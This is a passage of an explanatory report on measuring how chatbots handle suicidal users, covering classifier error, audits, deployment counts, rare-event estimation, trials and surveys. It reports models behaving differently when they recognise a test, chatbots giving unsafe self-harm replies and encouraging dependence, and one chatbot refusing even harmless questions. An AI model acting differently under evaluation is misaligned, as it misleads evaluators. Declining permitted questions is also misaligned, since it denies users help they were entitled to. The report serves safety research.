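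The case for regulation is weaker where experts disagree about what helps, such as how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. Kaveladze and colleagues propose to protect developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. This would give companies less reason to end difficult conversations, but if the guidelines called for something that drove suicidal people away, every company that wanted the protection would have a reason to do it.

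## How often risky exchanges occur in real use

Test conversations can show how a chatbot replies to someone in danger, but not how often people in danger write to it or how often it fails them in practice. A few companies have published counts from real conversations, but these events are so rare that small errors in detecting them can greatly change the counts.

### People who mention suicide to ChatGPT

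In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The figure of 1.2 million people a week comes from this estimate and implies about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This second estimate is broader because it includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan, but it is a share of messages, not people. OpenAI further estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these groups.

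OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better test scores for replies about suicide, but gives no new estimate of how many users mention it.

The 0.15% figure does not show whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because people may bring it thoughts they already had. If the 1.8% of American adults who make a suicide plan in a given year each spent four weeks in that state and told a chatbot about it every week, about 0.14% of adult users would show signs in an average week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The four weeks are a guess, and many people with plans would never tell a chatbot, so this calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. The figure could even rise if a chatbot became more helpful and people in crisis trusted it more as a result.

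The figure is also weak evidence about deaths. At the worldwide suicide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a week. Even if all 1,400 were among the 1.2 million, more than 99.8% of that group would survive the week.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use a classifier, a program that flags the ones that seem risky. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. The table shows the expected results for a million users.

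| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Users who do not | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 6,343 flags, 1,350 are correct, a positive predictive value of 21%. The classifier wrongly flags one in 200 of the users who show no signs, but there are so many of these users that they account for most of the flags.

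If the company reported every flag as a case, it would announce a prevalence of 0.63%, more than four times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows how accurate the classifier is:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected prevalence is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.15%. But the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. The company would calculate a prevalence of 0.04% if it believed the specificity was 99.4%, and 0.26% if it believed it was 99.6%. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, clinicians would have to check about 19,000 conversations that contain no signs of risk.

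OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and that small differences in measurement can greatly change its numbers. Its post does not give its system's sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot tell how far off the 0.15% figure might be.

Trends in these figures are no more reliable. If the specificity in the example fell from 99.5% to 99.3%, the number of flags would rise by nearly a third without any change in the users. A new definition can also raise the count. In 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations, because some signs of risk become clear only when several conversations are read together. If the company also used such notes for counting, it would identify more people at risk even if the true number had not changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that later figures might not be comparable.

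### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The most detailed public count comes from a much smaller product, Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and all the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

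The chatbot Ash can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier can show a banner with the same information. To look for failures, the researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times. It flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, of which Ash's classifier had already caught 456. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the other three were about self-harm without suicidal intent.

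The failure rate depends on the denominator. Three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of those the judge flagged, and 3.8% of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. The most useful denominator is the number of conversations in which someone was at risk. Psychologists who read a random sample of 600 conversations found six of these, or 1%. If that share holds for all 20,000, about 200 conversations involved someone at risk, and the product failed in about 1.5% of them, assuming the judge missed few cases.

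The random sample is the only check that did not depend on the judge, but it is too small to add much reassurance. The chatbot offered crisis resources in all six conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a failure. But with only six conversations, the failure rate among people at risk could be as high as 39%.

In the same sample, the judge flagged 11 conversations and was right about six, a positive predictive value of 55%. That is much higher than 21%, mainly because risk is more common among users of a mental health chatbot. If 0.15% of conversations contained a risk, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

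The audit also includes a trend caused mostly by a changed definition. The judge flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 224 of 10,000 from December, a fall of 61%. However, the researchers had raised the threshold from one flag in four readings to three in four, because the psychologists could not keep up. Under the December threshold, the September count would have been 258 and the fall only 13%, which could easily be chance.

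Ash also did well on most of the published tests that the researchers ran. On one, it gave a harmful reply to 0.4% of requests about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 44% for GPT-5.1. On a harder version of that test, Ash's rate rose to 10%. Two other tests did not distinguish between the models because every model scored close to 100%. On the 30 suicide questions that McBain and colleagues developed, Ash gave a direct answer 11% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5. But Ash answered only 5% of even the harmless questions with the lowest risk, so its low score may partly reflect a general tendency not to answer.

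These results cannot confirm or contradict the audit. The tests used Ash's model without the classifier or the banner, whereas the audit covered the whole product. The tests measured whether the model wrote something harmful, while the audit measured whether a person at risk received a phone number.

### When clinicians follow up

In Glasner and colleagues' study of the chatbot Sona, clinicians contacted every participant who set off an alert. Of the 650 people in the second group, 172 set off a total of 284 alerts in 30 days. Only 50 of these alerts came from conversations, and the rest from the depression questionnaire.

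Clinicians first tried to make contact after an average of 11.5 minutes, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%) in the second group. In the first group, where they relied on phone calls and email, they had reached 31%. More than half of the people they never reached in the second group kept talking to Sona, but this does not show they were safe.

The clinicians completed 71 risk assessments. In 30 of them, the person reported no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempts. In 40, the person reported one or the other but was not thinking of suicide at that moment, and in one the person was. So 58% of the assessed alerts were right if the aim was to find anyone with recent or past risk, but about 1% were right if the aim was to find people in immediate danger. The figures could be quite different among the people who never answered. The one person in immediate danger had set off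 an alert at the start of the study, but the clinicians reached them only after a second alert a month later.

In a separate set of test conversations, Sona's classifier flagged all 58 in which someone had active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of the 309 in which nobody was at risk. But the 309 didn't include ambiguous conversations, where most mistakes probably occur. The clinicians also looked for missed cases in the study itself, but only among participants who had already set off an alert.

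Such follow-up would be difficult at ChatGPT's scale. The classifier in the earlier example would flag about 5 million of 800 million users every week. If a clinician spent half an hour on each, this would take more than 60,000 full-time clinicians. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

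OpenAI also alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts did not work as intended. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that nobody outside the company knows how often the system fails to send an alert, how long alerts take to arrive or how many families have linked their accounts. Without the failure rate, the number of alerts sent reveals little about how many teenagers were in danger.

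### What the law requires companies to count

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they need not report how many users had such thoughts, how many replies were unsafe or how many users died. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but not to report how often either happens.

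The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it would rise if a company gained users, if its users became more distressed, or if its chatbot began offering a crisis line more readily. A chatbot that repeats its referral after every refusal, as Gemini 3.7 Flash usually did in the tests by Nepal and colleagues, might add ten referrals in one conversation, while one that stops after the first adds one. The public could calculate a rate if the law also required companies to report their number of users, and could learn more if it required a sample of conversations that clinicians had checked.

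Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* reports that the Federal Trade Commission began an investigation in September 2025 into how chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers.

### Unsafe replies in ordinary use

Counting people at risk shows how often a chatbot could do harm or good, and developers can also count how often it gives an unsafe reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count at OpenAI, based on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample included only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of each model, from users who let the company use their data. A language model checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including unsafe help with suicide or self-harm.

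They also tried to predict these rates before release. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast. The table compares the forecast with the rates observed after release, and with the models' failure rates on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused problems before.

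| Model | Unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 in real use | Forecast | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | – | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.3% |

Unsafe replies are roughly a thousand times rarer in real use than on the hard prompts, and the two rates are only loosely related. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on the hard prompts fell by 72%, but unsafe replies in real use fell by only 26%. Even that smaller improvement may not be real, because the GPT-5.4 rate is based on only about 26 unsafe replies among 700,000. Its 95% confidence interval, about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, includes the GPT-5.2 rate. Across the 20 behaviours, rates also typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

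Other kinds of reply that might affect suicide risk became more common. Replies that encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, compared with a forecast of 10.6.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. But for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming no change. The worst forecast, for a behaviour unrelated to suicide, was too low by a factor of 21, and the forecast for self-harm replies from GPT-5.2 was too low by a factor of almost four.

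Using real conversations also makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would inflate its scores. When Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell tests from real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations but mistook only 5% of real ones for tests. The simulated conversations were much closer to the real ones.

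### Replies too rare to sample

A few hundred thousand conversations are enough to estimate a rate of several per 100,000, but some failures may be much rarer and much worse. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous reply once in a million. If it writes a billion replies a day, about 1,000 of them would be dangerous in this way, yet a test of 100,000 replies would have a 90% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, evaluators would need 3 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would need nearly 100 million to estimate the rate to within 20%.

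Importance sampling gets around this by drawing replies from an altered version of the model that gives dangerous replies more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the real chatbot gives reply x to a particular message, and q(x) the probability that the altered version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. After drawing k replies x₁ to x_k from the altered version, researchers calculate

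estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Researchers weight each harmful reply by the probability that the real chatbot would produce it, divided by the probability that the altered version would.

| Reply | Chance in the real chatbot | Chance in the altered version | Weight (p/q) | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 in a million | 6% | 0.00001 | 60 |
| B | 0.4 in a million | 2% | 0.00002 | 20 |

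The weights add up to 60 × 0.00001 + 20 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million, which is the right answer. The typical error is about 11%, and plain sampling would need nearly 80 million replies to be as accurate.

The method works badly if the altered version rarely gives some of the replies that matter. If it gave B only once in 100,000 replies, 99% of tests with 1,000 replies would contain no B. The estimate from those tests would usually be close to 0.6 in a million, and the researchers would have no sign that it was too low. In the other 1% of tests, a single B would have a weight of 0.04 and raise the estimate to about 41 in a million. Hardly any single test would give the correct figure, even though the average over many tests would.

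In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on five fairly small models, using 313 harmful requests on various subjects. For most requests, an estimate from 1,000 replies matched one from 10,000 replies drawn in the ordinary way. They report that the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000.

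They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times. A test that asks each question once could therefore make a model look much safer than it will be for millions of users. Rewording a request sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one message may be a poor guide to how the chatbot will respond to someone who words the same thought differently.

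Another approach splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one reply in ten reaches some level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the next level, and so on for six levels, the most severe replies occur once in a million. Researchers can estimate each step from a modest number of replies, then multiply. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. Length is easy to grade, but applying the method to suicide would require a severity scale on which mildly bad replies lead towards the worst ones. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts artificially, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

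For even rarer events, researchers have mostly worked with very small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a model would produce one particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that importance sampling, one of Wu and Hilton's methods, often gave an estimate of zero in the rarest cases because it found no input that triggered the output. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of the model's internal calculations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

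Parulekar and Liu's version of the step-by-step approach was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better. For a reply that might contribute to a death, a company would probably rather overestimate than underestimate, but constant false alarms would waste the time of the people who fix problems.

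*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several altered versions of a model, so that the result depends less on any one version. It tests this method on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often the model writes something very hard to read. None of these studies estimated the rate of dangerous replies to suicidal people.

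### Extrapolating from the worst test questions

Importance sampling estimates the risk for one message at a time, but a product receives messages that no tester thought of. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how likely the worst of these messages would be to get a harmful reply. They measured the probability of a harmful reply to each test question, then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.

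Their method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier questions. Among the riskiest questions, the share S with a score above ψ roughly follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n questions, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. The method is based on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

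Suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a quarter, from four to three. The method assumes that the line stays straight, which means the number falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in questions, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The riskiest question in 10,000 should therefore produce a harmful reply about once in 180 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 50. Researchers can thus use a test of 1,000 questions to anticipate harmful replies to rarer questions that the test did not include.

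Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

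An estimate that is off by a factor of ten can still distinguish a problem that will occur daily from one that may never occur. The bigger concern is that the test questions may not resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and the questions in their simulated deployments from the same source, and their largest simulated deployments were far smaller than a popular chatbot's daily traffic. They did not test replies about self-harm. People in a suicidal crisis may write in ways that a set of invented questions does not include, and extrapolation cannot correct for that. For example, one Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for different levels of danger, which the chatbot interpreted correctly but its classifier missed.

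### From bad replies to harm

Even if these methods showed a company exactly how many people at risk wrote to its chatbot and how many unsafe replies they received, it would not know how many people had died as a result. At GPT-5.4's rate, a billion replies would include 37,000 with unsafe help about self-harm. If each raised the reader's risk of suicide by one in 100,000, because most readers were curious, writing fiction or able to find the same information elsewhere, they would cause fewer than one death. If each raised the risk by one in 1,000, they would cause 37.

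Replies that evaluators would mark as safe can also prevent or cause deaths. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 500,000 in a billion messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the chatbot's replies to those messages lowered the risk of suicide by an average of one in 10,000, they would prevent 50 deaths. They would cause 50 if they raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by keeping people away from someone who could help.

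A reply that counts as a failure may still have helped the user. In one of the three failures in the Ash audit, the chatbot calmed someone who wanted to cut themselves but gave no crisis line number. The user wrote in feedback that the urge had gone away.

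## What trials and surveys of chatbot users have measured

Researchers can use a randomised trial to estimate how a group of users would have felt without a chatbot, which they cannot learn from chat logs. Such trials suggest that some chatbots relieve depression and anxiety. But the largest trials did not make suicidal thoughts or attempts a main outcome, and researchers usually left out the people at greatest risk.

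### Who took part in the trials

The table describes the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot and two much larger trials.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Suicidal people left out | Suicide-related results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems | Waiting list | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks of follow-up | Those in treatment for active suicidality | 15 staff interventions over safety concerns |
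| ChatGPT | 981 US adults | Other set-ups of ChatGPT | 4 weeks | None specified | None among the main outcomes |
| Kai | 977 distressed Israeli students | Group therapy and a waiting list | 12 weeks, with follow-up 3 months later | Those who were acutely suicidal | None among the main outcomes |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot study as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, after both four and eight weeks. The differences were large, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, but they may overstate the benefit because participants rated their own symptoms and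 knew whether they had received the treatment.

According to Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality. Some participants still had suicidal thoughts. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal ideation, and corrected unsuitable chatbot replies, such as medical advice, 13 times.

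The 15 interventions do not show whether Therabot made anyone more or less suicidal, because the researchers had no equivalent count for people on the waiting list, who had no chatbot to confide in. The trial also tested Therabot with staff there to correct it. Most chatbots operate without such staff, and Therabot might have done worse without them.

### A trial that compared ChatGPT with itself

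Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the ChatGPT trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned people to one of nine set-ups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

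The differences between set-ups were small. For the same amount of use, people with a voice version ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of the chatbot but can't show how chatbots affect a population. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

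Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% are missing from the results because they dropped out, skipped too many surveys or daily conversations, or broke other rules. If a chatbot badly upset a few people, they might well be among the missing. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

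### The largest trial against a waiting list

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave 329 students Kai, a therapy chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. Another 324 attended weekly group therapy and 324 went on a waiting list. Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that Kai's software flagged as signs of acute distress.

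After 12 weeks, the chatbot group had improved 2.1 points more than the waiting-list group on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.9 points more on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire. Each difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. Among students who began above the usual cutoff for depression, 46.5% of those in the chatbot group were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 14.1% of those in the waiting-list group. The chatbot group was still ahead on both measures three months later, although only 64% of all the students were answering by then.

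More than half of each difference arose because students on the waiting list got worse. Average anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 points on the waiting list. If Kai prevented a decline, that is a real benefit, but students who wanted help and were told to wait may also have felt let down, which would exaggerate the effect. Kai also had better anxiety results than group therapy, but anxiety rose as much in the therapy groups as on the waiting list, so this was not a demanding comparison.

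The PHQ-9 includes the question about thoughts of death or self-harm that Glasner and colleagues used, so a trial that uses the full questionnaire collects some data on suicidal ideation even if ideation is not a stated outcome. Shoshani and colleagues' main results combine the answer to that question with eight others, so a fall in the total could come entirely from better sleep and appetite. Researchers could report the answers to that question separately for each group with almost no extra work.

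### Smaller trials

Much of this research has studied students. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, reviewed trials among university students separately because earlier reviews had often combined different age groups, kinds of treatment and comparison groups. The comparison group matters because chatbot users may improve more than people on a waiting list partly because they receive attention or expect to improve, so comparing the chatbot with another form of help is a stricter test.

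One trial among patients had less encouraging results than the Kai trial. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people in London who were waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, because the researchers randomised only 76 of the 2,161 patients they screened and lost contact with 30 of those 76.

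*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. The last group allowed a comparison with people who weren't assigned a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Each group had about 60 people, enough for a feasibility study but far too few to measure any effect on suicide attempts.

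Trials differ in which people at risk of suicide they exclude. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered treatments for social anxiety, excluded people with clear suicidal intent or plans and anyone who had attempted suicide in the previous three months, but accepted people with vaguer suicidal thoughts. Such rules are understandable when nobody knows how a new treatment will affect someone in crisis, but researchers can include people at higher risk, as the outreach trial with 18,882 outpatients did.

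### The smallest effect on attempts that the Kai trial could detect

About 900 in 100,000 American adults attempt suicide each year. At that rate, the chatbot group and the waiting list in the Kai trial would each have had about 0.7 attempts in 12 weeks. Even a reduction to zero would not have been statistically significant. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting harm only if the chatbot had increased attempts roughly fourteenfold, from 0.7 to about ten.

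Distressed students probably attempt suicide more often than the average adult, which would make an effect slightly easier to detect. But even if Kai had prevented every attempt, the trial would have had an 80% chance of showing this only if students on the waiting list attempted suicide at about twelve times the national rate. A 12-week trial would need about 210,000 participants to detect a 25% reduction from the national rate.

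Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, describes what appears to be the same trial and reports no serious adverse effects, but a group of 329 people at average risk would have about an even chance of no suicide attempts in 12 weeks. By the rule of three, the true risk could have been as high as 0.9% over that time, more than four times the national rate. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* quotes the investigators' conclusion that such chatbots are probably best used for early intervention or alongside other care.

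### Thirty people who credited Replika

Surveys can reach more people than most trials, including people whom trials exclude. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, a 2024 paper by Maples and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About 3% (30 people) reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Fang and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that chatbots may help prevent suicide. Freedenthal also mentions this 3% figure, but she says the chatbot had stopped the students from attempting suicide, which is a different claim because most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt.

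The students brought this up without being asked about suicide, so they were less likely to be giving the answer the researchers wanted. But this also makes the 3% hard to interpret, because other students may have had the same experience, or been made more suicidal by Replika, without mentioning it. A survey of Replika's users would also miss people who had quit because it upset them and anyone who had died.

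The students also had to judge what would have happened without Replika. Like visitors to NowMattersNow.org, some would have felt better soon afterwards anyway. Some of the 30 may be right that Replika made the difference, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many.

### The teenagers who reported encouragement to self-harm

*Risks and harms of conversational artificial intelligence (CAI) chatbot use among US youth* (Hinduja and Patchin, 2026) reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents. More than 60% had used conversational chatbots. In the survey, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, 13.0% reported that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts, and 47.1% reported at least one kind of harm. These figures are taken from a summary of the survey in a review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata,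 Hur and colleagues, 2026).

Nagata and colleagues do not specify whether these percentages are of all the adolescents or only of those who had used a chatbot. If they are of all the adolescents, about 510 reported encouragement to self-harm, which is nearly a quarter of the users. If they are only of users, a little over 300 did.

The meaning of the 14.7% figure also depends heavily on what the adolescents counted as encouragement. They might have meant that a chatbot urged them to hurt themselves when they were in distress, that a character in a dark role-play did so, or that a chatbot failed to object to something they wrote. Careless or joking answers could also have inflated the figure. If 5% of respondents said yes to everything, they would account for about a third of it. Younger adolescents reported these experiences more often, possibly because chatbots treat them worse, they use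 different chatbots, or they understood the questions differently.

The survey and OpenAI's finding of about 5 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 in ordinary use of ChatGPT measure different things, so they may not conflict, even though they seem to. If unsafe replies occurred at random, someone who received 3,200 replies, or about nine a day for a year, would have a 14.7% chance of seeing at least one. Unsafe replies probably cluster among people who raise the subject, so fewer people would see one. But adolescents also use companion chatbots, which may be much less safe than ChatGPT. The survey result is therefore possible, but it needs checking against actual conversations.

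### Benefit and harm by the same standard

The 3% figure for benefit and the 14.7% figure for harm are both self-reported, so they warrant equal caution. They cannot be combined into a net effect, because the 3% comes from adult users of a single product who volunteered the information, and the 14.7% comes from adolescents who answered questions about harm. A survey that asked only whether chatbots had ever helped would be equally lopsided toward benefit.

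Neither figure can be read as a number of deaths. At the US suicide rate, there would be about 0.14 suicides a year among the 1,006 Replika users, so Replika cannot plausibly have saved 30 lives among them. Adults make around 50 attempts for each suicide, so even preventing 30 attempts would correspond to less than one death. At the rate for ages 15 to 24, there would be about 0.5 suicides a year among the 3,466 young people, so the hundreds who reported encouragement to self-harm cannot represent hundreds of deaths, though such replies are bad whether or not anyone dies.

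Companies could reduce some of these problems by linking surveys to records of use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study to the ChatGPT trial, linked 4,076 survey responses to users' accounts. The researchers could then compare people's answers with a classifier's labels for their conversations, without relying on users' memories. But people chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, so those who did may have been unusually fond of ChatGPT or unusually unhappy with it. The survey also appeared only on the website, although the study was about users of a voice feature that was at first available only on phones.

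### Why users can look worse off when a chatbot helps

Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese university students in which chatbot users were more depressed than non-users. This could mean that chatbots make people depressed, or that depressed people are more likely to seek out a chatbot, a problem known as confounding by need. For the same reason, people who have recently seen a doctor are in worse health than people who have not.

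Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 are in distress. Of these, 40% use a chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the chatbot reduces the share of people with suicidal thoughts by a fifth in both groups.

| | Chatbot users | Users with suicidal thoughts | Non-users | Non-users with suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 400 | 160 (40%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Not in distress | 900 | 36 (4%) | 8,100 | 405 (5%) |
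| Total | 1,300 | 196 (15.1%) | 8,700 | 705 (8.1%) |

Users are nearly twice as likely as non-users to have suicidal thoughts, even though the chatbot helps all users equally. Researchers who compared people with the same level of distress would find the benefit, but only if they measured distress before people began using the chatbot. If they measured it afterwards, the chatbot might already have changed it, and adjusting for distress could then hide a benefit or a harm.

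The link between chatbot use and mental health seems to depend on why people use chatbots. In studies that Nagata and colleagues cite, young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. Confounding by need would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if emotional conversations with a chatbot did harm and homework questions did not.

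The same problem affects comparisons of light and heavy users within a trial. In the ChatGPT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. Fang and colleagues did not randomise the amount of use, so people whose lives got worse during the month may have used ChatGPT more as a result.

Surveys that link heavy chatbot use to loneliness can mislead, as the Kai trial shows. The loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with the chatbot, compared with 61 minutes for the least lonely, so a survey of Kai's users would have found that heavy use went with loneliness. Yet access to Kai reduced anxiety more among lonely students, by 2.9 points relative to the waiting list, compared with 1.1 points among students who were not lonely. The comparison with the waiting list is fairly trustworthy because the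 trial chose at random which lonely students got the chatbot.

Shoshani and colleagues also found that students who sent more messages improved more, and they suggest that heavier use explains why lonely students benefited. That explanation is less certain, because students who felt the chatbot was helping may have kept using it while others stopped. This kind of selection can make a chatbot look better than it is, which is the opposite of the bias that confounding by need can create.

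### Which comes first, distress or dependence?

Following the same people over time can help to separate the two directions. Nagata and colleagues describe a large study of Chinese adolescents that measured anxiety, depression and dependence on AI more than once. Such a study can fit two equations together:

later dependence = a × earlier dependence + b × earlier distress

later distress = c × earlier distress + d × earlier dependence

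The study found that distressed adolescents became more dependent on AI than others who started out equally dependent (a positive b). It did not find that dependent adolescents became more distressed than others who started out equally distressed (a positive d). Adolescents who used AI to escape their feelings or to find company accounted for much of the link between distress and dependence.

This is better evidence for confounding by need than a single survey could provide, but it does not show that chatbots are harmless. Bullying, for example, could make an adolescent anxious first and dependent on AI later, without the anxiety causing the dependence. The average d could also be near zero because AI harms a small group and helps another. The study was published in 2024, before the chatbots that adolescents use now, and it tracked anxiety and depression, not suicidal thoughts or attempts.

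## What reports of individual deaths can show

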